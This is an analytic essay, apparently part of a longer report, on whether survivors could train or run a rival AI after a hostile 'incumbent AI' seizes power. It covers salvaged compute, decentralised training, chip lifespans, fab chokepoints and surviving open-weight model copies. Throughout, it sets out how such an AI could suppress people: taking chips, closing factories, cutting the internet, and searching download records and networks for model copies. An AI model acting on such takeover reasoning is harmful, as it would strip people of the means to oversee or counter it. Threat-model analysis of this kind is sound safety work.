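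In case (b), a large society gets no new chips, so its supply depends mostly on how many existing chips the incumbent AI takes. The incumbent presumably runs on AI chips itself and would want the biggest data centres. If it took all the AI chips that the five American companies and the Chinese ones owned at the end of 2025, people would still have about 5 million H100-equivalents. If it took 99.9% of all AI chips, they would have 20,000. In either case, they would probably keep most of the gaming cards and home computers, because collecting those would mean searching hundreds of millions of homes.

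AI chips are spread unevenly, so most isolated groups of a thousand people, as in case (c), would have none, though a few might live near a data centre with thousands. If the world's hardware were spread evenly, each group would have two to four H100-equivalents and about a dozen gaming cards. At average speed, the dozen cards would match about three RTX 4090s. Byrnes thinks one RTX 4090 could run a human-level AI, so three would be enough by his estimate, but far short of the hundred his critic called for.

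Survivors could also have much more than an average share if whatever killed everyone else left the buildings standing. At the same average, an abandoned city that once had a million people would contain about 12,000 gaming cards. The group could use as many as it could find, carry home and power.

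## What a small or scattered set of chips could train

How much a group could train on salvaged chips depends on how many it has, how fast they are and how long it can wait. The training time is

*T* = *C* / (*N* × *F* × *U*),

where *C* is the training compute in FLOP, *N* is the number of chips and *F* is the rated speed of each chip in FLOP/s. *U* is the utilisation, the fraction of the rated speed that the training run achieves. Sixteen H100s at 40% utilisation perform 16 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 6.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, which gives these times:

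| Training compute | Time on sixteen H100s |
|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | 18 days |
| 10²³ FLOP | half a year |
| 3 × 10²³ FLOP (GPT-3) | a year and a half |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 5 years |
| 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP (DeepSeek-R1) | 20 years |

A group with only a dozen average gaming cards would need more than three years for 10²² FLOP.

The formula leaves out memory. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, which is enough to run R1. But at the usual 16 bytes per weight for training, they could train a model of at most 80 billion weights, and R1 has 671 billion. The group would have to train a smaller model, store each weight less precisely, or keep moving parts of the model in and out of slower memory. The formula also assumes that all sixteen chips keep working for 20 years.

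A group would be foolish to start a 20-year training run while methods are still improving quickly. If the compute needed falls by a factor of *r* each year, a run that starts after *t* years takes 20/*r*ᵗ years. The group finishes soonest if it starts when the run would take 1/ln *r* years.

| *r* | Years until the R1 run takes one year | Shortest total time, waiting included |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 6.4 | 6.9 years |
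| 3 | 2.7 | 3.7 years |
| 6 | 1.7 | 2.6 years |
| 16 | 1.1 | 1.8 years |
| 60 | 0.7 | 1.3 years |

Researchers measured these rates in industry, and survivors would probably progress more slowly. Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest a rate of 1.3 for very small training runs. At that rate, it would be 11 years before survivors could complete the R1 run in one year.

### Limits of eight and sixteen chips

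Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares suggest letting people own up to about eight H100s without monitoring in *But you're advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips*, a web page that accompanies their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Eight H100s could perform about 10²³ FLOP of training a year at 40% utilisation, but they don't derive the limit from that figure. They argue that hampering a few people's projects with too low a limit is better than killing everyone with too high a one. Nine H100s, enough to exceed the limit, cost at least $270,000, so the limit would affect few individuals.

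MIRI's draft treaty sets the limit at 16 H100-equivalents or 1,280 gigabytes of chip memory, whichever a set of chips exceeds first. Anything larger has to be in a monitored facility. Scher and colleagues also propose limits on training:

- Anyone may train a model with less than 10²² FLOP without asking.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, inspectors from the United States and China must approve the run, which may use only methods on an approved list.
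- The treaty bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP.
- It also bans post-training above 10²³ FLOP for models that already exist when it takes effect.

The proposed treaty sets one threshold at 10²² FLOP because hobbyists wouldn't reach it by accident and models of that size have so far seemed harmless. The ban starts slightly below the compute used for some of the strongest models of mid-2025, to leave a margin for better methods. The limit on post-training is lower because developers have already released the weights of many models that took more than 10²⁴ FLOP to train. A treaty can't stop people from using those weights, but it might stop them from making large changes to them.

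The chip limit fits these thresholds. Scher and colleagues calculate that sixteen H100s would reach 10²² FLOP in 7.3 days and 10²⁴ FLOP in two years. Their times are shorter than those in the first table because they assume 50% utilisation and 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles an H100's speed. Under either set of assumptions, sixteen chips can easily reach the lower threshold, but reaching the upper one would be impractical. Scher and colleagues considered a smaller chip limit but thought it would be harder to enforce.

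One criticism of such limits is that they are too strict and could affect ordinary computers. The best consumer graphics cards are probably within a factor of ten of an H100, and 54 linked RTX 4090s would exceed the treaty's memory limit. So would eleven desktop computers with 128 gigabytes each, if their processors count as AI chips. The draft leaves the exact definition to an annex. The limit would affect some small businesses and university departments, but hardly any households.

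The criticism that the limits are too loose is more serious, and Scher and colleagues stress it themselves. If the compute needed falls threefold each year, as they assume, a limit of 16 H100s would have to drop to about five after one year and to less than one after three. They say the limit might have to drop to eight, and that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous if the trend continued. A single invention could also make the limits too loose without warning. They cite an estimate that the Transformer alone cut the compute needed 7.2-fold.

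Both proposals therefore include a ban on research. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that people could study existing language models even if nobody built new ones, learn something about how intelligence works, and invent algorithms that need far less compute. If Byrnes is right that one gaming card could run a human-level AI, neither chip limit is low enough once somebody knows the method.

An incumbent AI that wanted to prevent a rival would face the same uncertainty. But it wouldn't care about hobbyists or universities, so it could set the limit at zero.

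### Why ordinary training needs fast connections

Sixteen H100s in two neighbouring servers can exchange data quickly, but most chips survivors might find would be scattered, and slow connections between them could waste most of their computing power.

The simplest way to split a training run across machines is to give each one a full copy of the model and its own part of each batch of text. Each machine calculates a gradient, which has one number for every weight, showing how to change that weight to improve the model's predictions. The machines average their gradients and all make the same change, so their copies remain identical for the next batch. Chips in a data centre update each other several times a second, according to *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare*, from the AI news site Transformer.

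Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) works out what would happen over home internet connections, which typically upload about 60 megabits a second. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion weights. If each gradient value takes 32 bits and a machine has to send and receive the whole gradient, one exchange takes

2 × 671 × 10⁹ × 32 / (60 × 10⁶) ≈ 7 × 10⁵ seconds,

or about eight days. Training the model took about 235,000 such exchanges, which would add up to 5,000 years.

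DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, makes these exchanges much rarer. Every machine starts from the same weights *θ* and trains its own copy for *H* steps without contacting the others. It then calculates how far its weights have moved,

Δ = *θ* − *θ*′,

where *θ*′ stands for its new weights. The machines exchange these differences, average them, and use the average to update the shared weights:

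*θ* ← *θ* − *α* × (average of Δ).

The factor *α* sets how far to move. Every machine then starts again from the new *θ*.

Exchanging data once every *H* steps cuts the traffic by a factor of *H*. The copies of the model drift apart between exchanges, so the result differs slightly from ordinary training, but the DiLoCo experiments showed only a small loss of quality with *H* as high as 500. The loss grows with the number of machines. Going from one machine to eight has the same effect as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5. Epoch AI extrapolates that 10,000 machines would need about six times the compute of a central run.

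Developers can also compress what the machines send. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) used a variant called SparseLoCo, in which each machine sends only the 64 largest values from every block of 4,096 and rounds them to two bits. It adds most of what it left out to its next message, so little information is lost for good. This compression makes each message 146 times smaller. With *H* also set to 30, total traffic was more than 4,000 times lower than in ordinary training.

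### The largest runs over the internet

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes two uses of these methods, by large companies linking several of their own data centres and by volunteers pooling their computers over the internet. The second is closer to what survivors would have to do. The table lists the main runs of that kind up to mid-2026. Compute is estimated at 6 FLOP per weight per token for every run except INTELLECT-1.

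| Model | Weights | Tokens | Training compute | Hardware | Time on sixteen H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² FLOP | up to 14 groups of eight H100s | 4 months |
| Consilience (2025) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 3 × 10²³ FLOP | not given | 17 months |
| Covenant-72B (March 2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 5 × 10²³ FLOP | up to 20 groups of eight B200s | 2.4 years |
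| Pluralis-8B (July 2026) | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 3 × 10²² FLOP | 330 machines, mostly with consumer cards | 7 weeks |

Covenant-72B took about an eighth of the compute used for R1. Lidin and colleagues compared it with earlier models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge on which guessing scores 25%. Covenant-72B scored 67.1%, INTELLECT-1 32.7%, and an early version of Consilience 24.2%. LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta trained in a data centre on nearly twice as much text, scored 65.6% and did better than Covenant-72B on some tests of common sense. The best model trained over the internet was therefore about as good as a data-centre model released almost three years earlier.

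The chips in the Covenant run trained for 20 minutes at a time and then spent about 70 seconds exchanging results, so they were training 94.5% of the time. This percentage isn't the utilisation *U* in the formula. With all 20 groups taking part, the number of tokens per round implies about 8 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, roughly a fifth of the chips' rated speed. About 200 H100s in one building would match that speed at 40% utilisation.

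0G Labs (2026) claims to have trained a model with 107 billion weights in an earlier and larger run in July 2025, using methods developed with China Mobile. It cites a published paper on the work, but promises to release weights and test scores only for a new version of the model.

Pluralis-8B is much smaller, but it is better evidence of what people could do with salvaged hardware. DiLoCo normally requires every participant to hold a complete copy of the model, which is why each group in the Covenant run needed eight of Nvidia's B200 data-centre chips. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, instead divided their model's layers into seven stages and gave each machine only one stage. A batch of text passes through one machine at each stage, and its gradients return the same way. The team compressed the data passing between stages about a hundredfold. Machines holding the same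 stage occasionally average a small part of their weights while training continues.

The run took 40 days, and the model learned almost as well as one trained centrally. For each unit of rated computing power, the network processed 63% as many tokens as a set of H100s would have. But consumer cards are slow, and many machines took part only part of the time. Two servers with sixteen H100s between them, running at 40% utilisation, would have finished the same training in 47 days, so the whole network was only slightly faster than two servers.

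### Bandwidth and unreliable machines

Even compressed messages are large. Based on SparseLoCo's figures, each group in the Covenant run had to send about 2 gigabytes per round and download nearly 40 gigabytes from the others. Lidin and colleagues give a download limit of 500 megabits a second for each node. At that speed, 40 gigabytes would take more than ten minutes. The reported 70 seconds would make sense if the limit applied to each chip instead of each group of eight. In that case, a participant with one ordinary connection would spend about a third of the time waiting.

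When a model is split into stages across machines, the connections between them matter less as the model gets larger. If engineers double the width of the model's layers, the data passing between stages doubles, but the calculation in each stage roughly quadruples. The machines therefore spend a larger share of their time calculating. Bigger models still need more machines or more memory per machine.

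Even in a data centre, ordinary training stops whenever one chip fails. Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days (Avraham et al.). Meta's engineers could restart from a saved copy and replace faulty chips with spares. In the Pluralis run, machines joined 669 times and left 607 times, an average of one arrival or departure every 45 minutes. Restarting each time would have left little time for training, so the software routed each batch around missing machines.

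Avraham and colleagues also tested how much disruption training could tolerate, using models with about a billion weights. Training still worked when some machines were ten times as fast as others. The model learned less well when fewer than about 85% of the machines took part in the averaging, but recovered once the failing machines were removed from the group.

Covenant relied on a reserve of willing participants. It could use up to 20 groups at a time and averaged about 17, while around 24 offered to take part. It paid them through a blockchain, so others had a reason to join when one left. Survivors would have no such reserve, and every machine they lost would slow the rest of the run.

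### How far the method could grow

Epoch AI found that the compute used in the largest decentralised training runs had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year. At the end of 2025 these runs still used about a thousandth of the compute of the largest data-centre runs, which were growing about fivefold a year. Epoch thinks developers could train much larger models by combining the known ways of saving bandwidth, though many of these are untested at scale. It expects developers to have more trouble finding enough chips than dealing with limited bandwidth.

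It uses two older projects to estimate how many they might get. Folding@home, in which volunteers lent their computers to simulate proteins, reached 2.43 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s at its peak. A network running at that speed for 100 days could perform 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, five times what training R1 took. This estimate is generous because it assumes that training could use the full peak speed. Bitcoin's network has about $30 billion worth of equipment, and the same money spent on AI hardware would be enough for a training run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

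From these comparisons, Epoch concludes that the networks could grow 30- to 3,000-fold, and that longer runs could raise the compute per model 50- to 5,000-fold. It doesn't expect the networks to catch up with the largest companies this decade. Large numbers of people with money, electricity and a working internet built Folding@home and the Bitcoin network, so the estimate is most relevant to the large society in case (b).

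Suppose such a society had only 0.1% of the AI chips sold by the end of 2025, in 1,250 sets of sixteen H100s. At 20% utilisation, the chips would perform 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s and could match R1's training compute in 12 days. Extending Epoch's estimate of the efficiency lost by using many machines raises this to about seven weeks. But no single set has enough memory to train a model of R1's size, so people would have to split the model across several sets, and nobody has done that over the internet with so large a model. They would also need the internet for the whole seven weeks, and an incumbent AI could shut it down.

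An isolated group wouldn't need the internet if it brought its hardware together, because ordinary network cables are faster than most home connections. If it salvaged all 12,000 gaming cards from an abandoned city of a million people and reached 20% utilisation, it would match R1's compute in about two and a half years, not counting any slowdown from using so many machines. The cards would draw roughly 3 megawatts continuously, about the full output of a large wind turbine. The group would also have to keep thousands of old computers running together, far more than the 330 machines in total in the Pluralis network.

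## How long chips last and whether they could be replaced

An incumbent AI that had closed the chip factories might not need to hunt for the remaining chips if they would all stop working within a few years. Published failure rates for AI chips range from under 1% to about a third per year, mostly because researchers count different things as failures.

### How chips and servers fail

An H100 is a processor packaged with stacks of memory. A typical server holds eight of them, along with ordinary processors, network cards, power supplies, disks and fans. A fault in almost any of these parts can stop the server.

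Memory tends to fail a little at a time. An error-correcting code can repair one wrong bit in a small block of memory, but it can only detect two. When it detects two, recent Nvidia chips replace the faulty row with a spare, until the spares run out. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) covers two and a half years of errors on Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois. Most double-bit errors occurred while engineers were still testing the machine, and they affected only six of 848 chips. A small control processor inside the chips hung much more often, and someone then had to reset the chip or restart the server.

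Heat does slower damage. The materials in a chip expand by different amounts as they warm, so repeated heating and cooling can crack solder and loosen contacts. Delta's servers lost contact with a chip 31 times in 855 days, which Cui and colleagues say often happens for this reason. Titan, an American supercomputer that ran for nearly seven years, had 18,688 Nvidia chips. Engineers had to rework the chips' mechanical assembly twice and their circuit boards once. *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* found that a chip's reliability depended on how well it got rid of heat.

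The network is fairly reliable by comparison. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) quotes figures from Alibaba, where 0.057% of the links between servers and switches fail each month, or less than 1% a year. Many problems are not caused by hardware. *From Noisy Telemetry to Actionable Warnings* (2026) attributes 41% of the repair tickets from a ByteDance cluster with over 1,000 chips to hardware, 46% to software and 13% to the building or its surroundings.

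### Measured failure rates

The most quoted rate comes from Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s. According to TrendForce, 148 of the 419 interruptions in 54 days were chip failures, including faults in the links between chips, and 72 were memory failures. The yearly rate per chip is

(148 + 72) / (16,384 × 54/365) ≈ 0.09,

or 9%. Epoch AI counts a wider set of 268 chip-related failures in the same run, which comes to 11% a year, or one failure per chip every nine years.

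These failures interrupted training but didn't necessarily destroy a chip. *Leto* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2026) cites a study of 19 large ByteDance training jobs in which restarting on the same hardware solved 22.7% of failures, and a smaller study in which it solved 73%. Operators also take servers out of service because they are slow or look likely to fail (*From Detection to Recovery*, 2026), so even a count of removed servers would overstate the number of dead chips. The 9% is therefore probably too high for new chips, and a 54-day run can't show what happens to chips after five or ten years.

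Meta has since published figures for a newer run on about 32,000 chips. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, report 2.3 interruptions a day for every 1,000 servers, compared with 3.8 in the Llama 3 run. Of the 678 interruptions, 155 came from the chips' stacked memory and 59 from other parts of the chips. If each server held eight chips, these 214 interruptions amount to a fault rate of about 3% per chip per year. Adding the 122 faults in devices attached to the servers' internal connections, only some of which were AI chips, raises the rate to 5%.

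Memory was the largest single cause of failures in Meta's newer run, whereas Cui and colleagues found memory far more reliable than the rest of the chip. Newer chips have more memory that can fail, which may explain part of the difference. Kim and colleagues cite a finding that H100s have uncorrectable memory errors 3.2 times as often as older A100s.

For *DumpsterCluster*, Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026) built a cluster from 128 second-hand V100 GPUs and ran it for a year. Of 58 incidents, 50 needed only a reset. In the other eight, the team replaced five CPUs, two network cards and one V100.

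Cao and colleagues give an annual failure rate of 6.25%, but they calculated it by dividing all eight broken parts, only one of which was a V100, by the number of V100s. The rate for V100s alone is one in 128, or 0.8%. The true rate could still be as high as 4%, because one failure is too few for a precise estimate and the team had already tested the chips and thrown out the weak ones.

*ReviveMoE* (2026) quotes much higher hardware failure rates of 2–5% a month at IBM, with many of the failures needing repair by the supplier, which would not be available to survivors.

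The Titan supercomputer provides the longest record of chip failures. *SSH-Net* (2026) analyses first failures among 19,319 chips, including replacements, and finds that 4,220 lost contact with their server or had an uncorrectable memory error. *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* covers more than 100,000 chip-years, which puts the rate of first failures at about 4% a year. But Epoch AI cites an earlier paper that gives an average of 2.9 years between failures per chip. Some chips failed repeatedly, and the reworks removed many early chips, which may explain part of the gap.

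Over 95% of the chips in the best-cooled position in the Titan supercomputer survived three years, and Amazon's cloud division said in February 2026 that it had never retired a server with A100s, a chip from 2020. Sean Goedecke cites both facts in *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, which traces the common claim that AI chips last three years at most to an anonymous interview with someone described as an architect at Google.

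Much of the public argument over chip lifespans is about money. Critics quoted by SpaceDaily in December 2025 said AI chips realistically last two or three years, while Nvidia defended four to six. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) explains that a working chip becomes worthless to its owner once its electricity and cooling cost more than its output earns. Survivors who couldn't buy newer chips would keep using the old ones.

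### How many chips would be left

If a fraction *f* of the chips fails each year and nobody repairs them, the number left after *t* years is

*N*(*t*) = *N*₀ × (1 − *f*)ᵗ.

At 9% a year, 1,000 chips leave 1,000 × 0.91¹⁰ ≈ 390 after ten years. This formula assumes that an old chip is no more likely to fail than a new one. Epoch AI instead assumes that lifetimes cluster around an average of five years, with a standard deviation of 1.5 years, and that makes an enormous difference later on:

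| Assumption | After 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% fail each year | 951 | 904 | 818 |
| 4% fail each year | 815 | 665 | 442 |
| 9% fail each year | 624 | 389 | 152 |
| Average life of 5 years (Epoch AI) | 500 | fewer than 1 | 0 |
| Average life of 9 years, same spread | 996 | 252 | 0 |

Epoch AI assumes that chips last five years on average, a midpoint between estimates of three and nine. It describes the measurements behind those estimates as lower bounds, because some failures did not permanently disable the chip. It uses the assumption to subtract failed chips from its estimate of the total computing power of Nvidia's chips, and the choice has little effect on the result. In early 2025 the total was about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP/s with an average life of either five or nine years, and 3 × 10²¹ with three. Failures had therefore removed at most around a quarter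 of the world's installed computing power, because most of the chips were new. Survivors would lose a larger share over time, because their chips would all age and no new ones would be added.

Chip failures also limit what a small group could train. If 9% of chips failed each year, sixteen H100s would provide about 170 chip-years before the last one died. Training DeepSeek-R1 takes a little over 300 chip-years, so the 20-year run described earlier would never finish. The group would need at least 30 chips to complete it. At a 4% annual failure rate, sixteen chips could complete the run in 40 years.

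Running a stored model is easier. At one byte per weight, R1 needs at least nine H100s. If 9% of the chips failed each year, the sixteen chips would fall to nine after about six years. If the group stored each weight in half a byte, which makes the model slightly worse, five chips would be enough, and the group could keep running it for about twelve years.

### Spare parts, light use and storage

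Those estimates assume that only chips fail. Cao and colleagues replaced eight parts in 16 servers in a year, so a group with two similar servers would need about one part a year. Without a spare, a failed main board could put eight working H100s out of use. The group could take parts from other servers of the same type. Fixing half of all failures would raise the number of chips left after ten years from 390 to about 630.

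A few bad chips often cause most of the problems. One chip in Delta produced 99% of the most disruptive memory errors, and *When GPUs Fail Quietly* (2026) describes a server that lost contact with its chips three times in ten months. Survivors with more hardware than they can power could set such machines aside. *When GPUs Fail Quietly* suggests running unreliable parts more slowly, which also reduces heat.

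Using chips less should make them last longer, but nobody has published how much longer. The gain may depend on the pattern of use. A chip that runs all day and cools every night goes through 365 heat cycles a year, which could damage its solder more than running continuously at a steady temperature.

Keeping most of the chips in storage could help much more. Suppose a group has 1,000 chips, runs 100 at a time, loses 9% of those a year and replaces each one from storage. If the stored chips never failed, the 900 spares would keep 100 running for a century. They would fail eventually, since moisture corrodes contacts, capacitors dry out and the memory holding a machine's start-up software slowly loses its charge. There are no public data on what share of AI servers would start after 10 or 20 years in a dry room. Home computers from the 1980s often still work, sometimes with new capacitors,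 but their parts were far larger and simpler.

### Power and cooling for sixteen H100s

A server H100 draws up to 700 watts, so the sixteen in the group's two servers draw up to about 11 kilowatts. Data centres use roughly twice the rated power of their chips, according to Epoch AI, because the other server components and the cooling also use power and some is lost in the power supply. Running the two servers would therefore take about 22 kilowatts, or nearly 200,000 kilowatt-hours a year.

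A diesel generator sold for a farm or a small business can supply that much. It would burn six or seven litres an hour, or nearly 60,000 litres a year, and untreated diesel starts to go bad within a year or two. Solar panels need no fuel, but the group would need 300 to 500 panels of 400 watts, depending on the climate, and about as much battery capacity as five electric cars to last through the night. In a place with dark winters, the group would need many more panels or have to shut down for part of the year.

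Nearly all the electricity ends up as heat, about as much as a dozen portable heaters give off. In a cool climate, fans and filtered outside air could remove it. A small hydroelectric plant would make both power and cooling easier to provide, and a settlement that ran its servers only while the sun shone could do without batteries.

Older chips need much more power for the same work. The 128 V100s in the second-hand cluster have the same combined rated speed as sixteen H100s, but draw more than three times the power. They were also much slower in practice, handling about 1,500 tokens a second on a language model with 70 billion weights, while eight H100s handled nearly 20,000.

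### What it takes to make a modern chip

Survivors could avoid these limits if they could make new chips. An H100's processor has 80 billion transistors, and making one depends on companies in several countries. Some of those companies have no competitors.

Making a chip begins with design software, most of which comes from Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens. The chips are built on wafers, which are thin discs of extremely pure silicon crystal. Two Japanese companies supply about half of them. To put a circuit on a wafer, a machine coats it with a light-sensitive chemical, projects a pattern onto it and washes part of the coating away. Other machines etch the exposed areas, add new material or implant atoms that change how the silicon conducts. The factory repeats these steps for dozens of layers, and a wafer spends roughly three months there.

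The projection step is called lithography, and the finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet light. Only ASML, a Dutch company, sells machines that use it. Each machine produces the light by firing a laser at tens of thousands of tin droplets a second, then steers it with mirrors that only the German company Zeiss can make. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, uses these machines to make the H100's processor.

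SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all the stacked memory that goes beside the processor. TSMC then joins the processor and memory on a shared piece of silicon and mounts that on a base. Almost all the insulating film in these bases comes from the Japanese company Ajinomoto.

An incumbent AI could therefore stop the production of new H100s by closing a handful of sites. Even if people in case (b) still had all the engineers from those sites, they would need years to rebuild them. A new leading-edge factory takes about three years and more than $10 billion to build, even when every supplier is operating. The survivors would also have to rebuild the suppliers and some of the suppliers' suppliers.

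### What older factories and hobbyists could make

People could still make slower chips with simpler equipment. Manufacturers name each generation of their process after a length, and a smaller length means finer detail, although recent names no longer correspond to the size of any particular part. The speeds below for the V100, A100 and H100 come from Cao and colleagues.

| Process | Example | Peak speed | Number needed to match one H100 |
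|---|---|---|---|
| 10 micrometres | Intel 4004 (1971) | under 10⁵ instructions a second | over 10 billion |
| 0.8 micrometres | Intel Pentium (1993) | 7 × 10⁷ FLOP/s | 15 million |
| 90 nanometres | Processor of the PlayStation 3 (2006) | 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s | 5,000 |
| 28 nanometres | Titan's Nvidia chips (2012) | 4 × 10¹² FLOP/s | 250 |
| 12 nanometres | V100 (2017) | 1.25 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s | 8 |
| 7 nanometres | A100 (2020) | 3.1 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s | 3 |
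| 4 nanometres | H100 (2022) | 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 1 |

TSMC made the A100 without extreme ultraviolet light, so losing ASML's newest machines would reduce chip speed by only about a factor of three. People would still need the previous generation of lithography machines, which ASML and the Japanese company Nikon make.

28-nanometre factories are more useful than the table suggests. Titan's chips were built for scientific simulation, at higher precision than AI needs. Google's first TPU, from 2015, was also made with a 28-nanometre process, but it did only 8-bit arithmetic for running trained models. It performed 92 trillion 8-bit operations a second, about a twentieth of an H100's rate. Its memory was about a hundred times slower than an H100's, which would severely limit its speed on a large language model. These older factories are spread over more countries than the newest ones, and an incumbent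 AI trying to stop all useful production would have to close them as well.

Hobbyists have made only chips far simpler than those used for AI. The best known is Sam Zeloof, who made a chip with six transistors in his parents' garage in New Jersey in 2018 and one with 100 transistors in 2021. The second had features about 10 micrometres across, like those of the Intel 4004, while an H100 has 800 million times as many transistors. Zeloof started with wafers that a factory had already made and coated, and used second-hand laboratory equipment. An isolated group that matched the 4004 would gain nothing for AI, since any salvaged phone is far faster.

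The chip industry took about 50 years to get from the first integrated circuits to 28-nanometre chips. People starting again would know which methods worked and might have textbooks and broken machines to study, so they could skip many dead ends. But they would have far fewer workers and customers. No one has estimated how long it would take them.

### How long the hardware would stay usable

In case (b), if 9% of the chips failed each year and none were repaired, a society left with 20,000 H100s would have about 7,800 after ten years and 3,000 after twenty. Those 7,800 could match R1's training compute in about 15 days at 40% utilisation, or in about 30 days at the 20% assumed earlier for scattered chips. As long as algorithmic progress cut the compute needed for a given ability by more than about 10% a year, people could train better models each year even as their chips failed. That yearly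 improvement would end if the chips wore out at around the same time. With an average life of nine years and Epoch AI's spread of lifetimes, continuous use would leave about 5,000 chips after ten years and almost none after fifteen. A society could make its stock last longer by keeping part of it switched off, and if it still had older factories, it could keep making slower chips indefinitely.

In case (c), a group with two servers and few spare parts could probably use them for five to fifteen years. A lack of fuel or the early failure of an essential part could end that sooner. With a warehouse of similar machines to take parts from, the same group might keep two servers running for several decades, though this depends mostly on how well chips keep in storage. It couldn't make a replacement for even one H100. If an incumbent AI closed every chip factory and then waited, most isolated groups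 would lose their AI hardware within a generation.

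## Stored copies of open-weight models and what they give a rebuilding group

Model weights can outlast the chips that run them, because anyone with a working computer can copy them onto a new disk before the old one fails. A group with DeepSeek-R1 on a disk already has a model that sixteen H100s would need 20 years to produce. The group still needs software and enough memory to run it, and R1 alone wouldn't threaten an incumbent AI. The weights are relevant to building a rival mainly if survivors could use them to make a stronger AI.

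### File sizes

A model with *N* weights, stored in *b* bits each, takes up

size = *N* × *b* / 8 bytes.

A trillion weights at 4 bits each take up 500 gigabytes. Developers often release a model at more than one precision. Thinking Machines, an American company, published its model Inkling at both 16 and 4 bits in July 2026, according to *Hugging Face Hub · Release Report* (lvwerra, 2026). The sizes of two models in the table come from Willison (2026).

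| Model | Weights | At 16 bits | At 8 bits | At 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 27 billion | 54 GB | 27 GB | 14 GB |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 billion | 1,342 GB | 671 GB | 336 GB |
| Inkling | 952 billion | 1,904 GB | 952 GB | 476 GB |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.7 trillion | 3,400 GB | 1,700 GB | 850 GB |

All four models at 4 bits would fit on one 2-terabyte external hard disk, and the smallest would fit on a cheap USB stick.

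### How many copies there are

Most people get open-weight models from Hugging Face, a website that hosts them. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) gives the site's download counts for the largest models as of 23 May 2026. DeepSeek-R1 had 24.8 million, Meta's Llama-3.1-405B had 20.6 million, and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 had 11.7 million after only four months.

Download counts are a poor guide to how many copies survive. They include any request for a model's files, so a program that fetches the same model every night adds 365 downloads a year, while a company that downloads a model once and copies it to a thousand servers adds only one. Nobody knows how many complete copies of R1 exist. If one download in 10,000 left a copy that somebody still has, there are about 2,500.

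Small models are much more common than large ones. Lambert and Brand found that models with under 10 billion weights account for about three quarters of downloads. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B was downloaded 152 million times. Fortune (2026) reported that Alibaba's Qwen models were downloaded more than 3 billion times in six months, though CCPIT, a Chinese trade-promotion body, gives the same number as a cumulative total. Most Qwen downloads are of small versions. theCUBE Research puts Qwen's recent downloads at about 55 times those of Moonshot, whose models are larger.

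People also publish altered versions, many of which contain nearly all of the original model. Constellation Research quotes a count of 151,448 Qwen derivatives on Hugging Face. But copying is very uneven. About half of the models on the site have fewer than 200 downloads each, according to Hugging Face (2026), so an obscure model could easily disappear.

A developer that withdraws an open-weight model can't delete the copies on other people's disks or switch them off, because they run without an internet connection. In April 2024 a Microsoft team withdrew its model WizardLM-2 soon after release because the team had skipped a required safety test. Users had already downloaded the weights, and some put copies back online.

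An incumbent AI could do more to find stored copies than a developer can. It could check Hugging Face's records to see who downloaded which models, and search every computer it could reach over a network. It would probably find most copies in data centres quickly. A disk in a drawer would be much harder to find, especially if its owner had copied the files from a friend.

### How long a disk keeps its data

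Flash drives store each bit as a small electric charge, which slowly leaks away. The industry standard for consumer solid-state drives requires a worn-out drive to keep its data for one year without power at 30°C. A new drive in a cool room should keep its data much longer. Hard disks and tape store data magnetically, and archival discs store it as marks burned into a stable layer. The lifetimes below are rough and assume nobody powers or refreshes the copy.

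| Medium | Likely life on a shelf | Usual weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Flash drive | one year to perhaps ten | charge leaks faster from warm or worn drives |
| Hard disk | perhaps 5 to 20 years | the motor or reading heads seize |
| Magnetic tape | 15 to 30 years | the group needs a matching tape drive |
| Archival disc | decades to centuries; one maker claims 1,000 years | a disc holds 100 GB at most, and the group needs a disc drive |

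A group that knows it has a copy of a model's weights can copy the files to another disk every few years, which takes hours. It can also check each file against its checksum, a short number calculated from the file's contents that changes if any bit changes. Forgotten copies are more likely to be damaged or incomplete because nobody maintains them. DeepSeek published R1 as 163 files, and the model won't run properly if one of them is missing.

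If each copy has a chance *p* of being lost over some period, and the losses are independent, the chance of losing all *N* copies is

*P* = *p*^*N*.

If each of 2,500 copies of R1 independently had a 99% chance of disappearing, the chance that none would survive would be 0.99²⁵⁰⁰, or about one in 80 billion.

The losses wouldn't be independent if the incumbent AI were looking for the copies. If its search had a 99.9% chance of finding each of the 2,500 copies, it would have an 8% chance of finding them all and would miss two or three on average. To be 99% sure of finding them all, its chance of missing any given copy could be no more than four in a million.

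A shared cause does even more damage to the formula. If there is a chance *s* of some event that destroys every copy at once, then

*P* = *s* + (1 − *s*) × *p*^*N*,

and no number of copies can bring *P* below *s*. Twenty years without electricity might be such an event for copies on flash drives, since all of them would be losing their charge over the same period.

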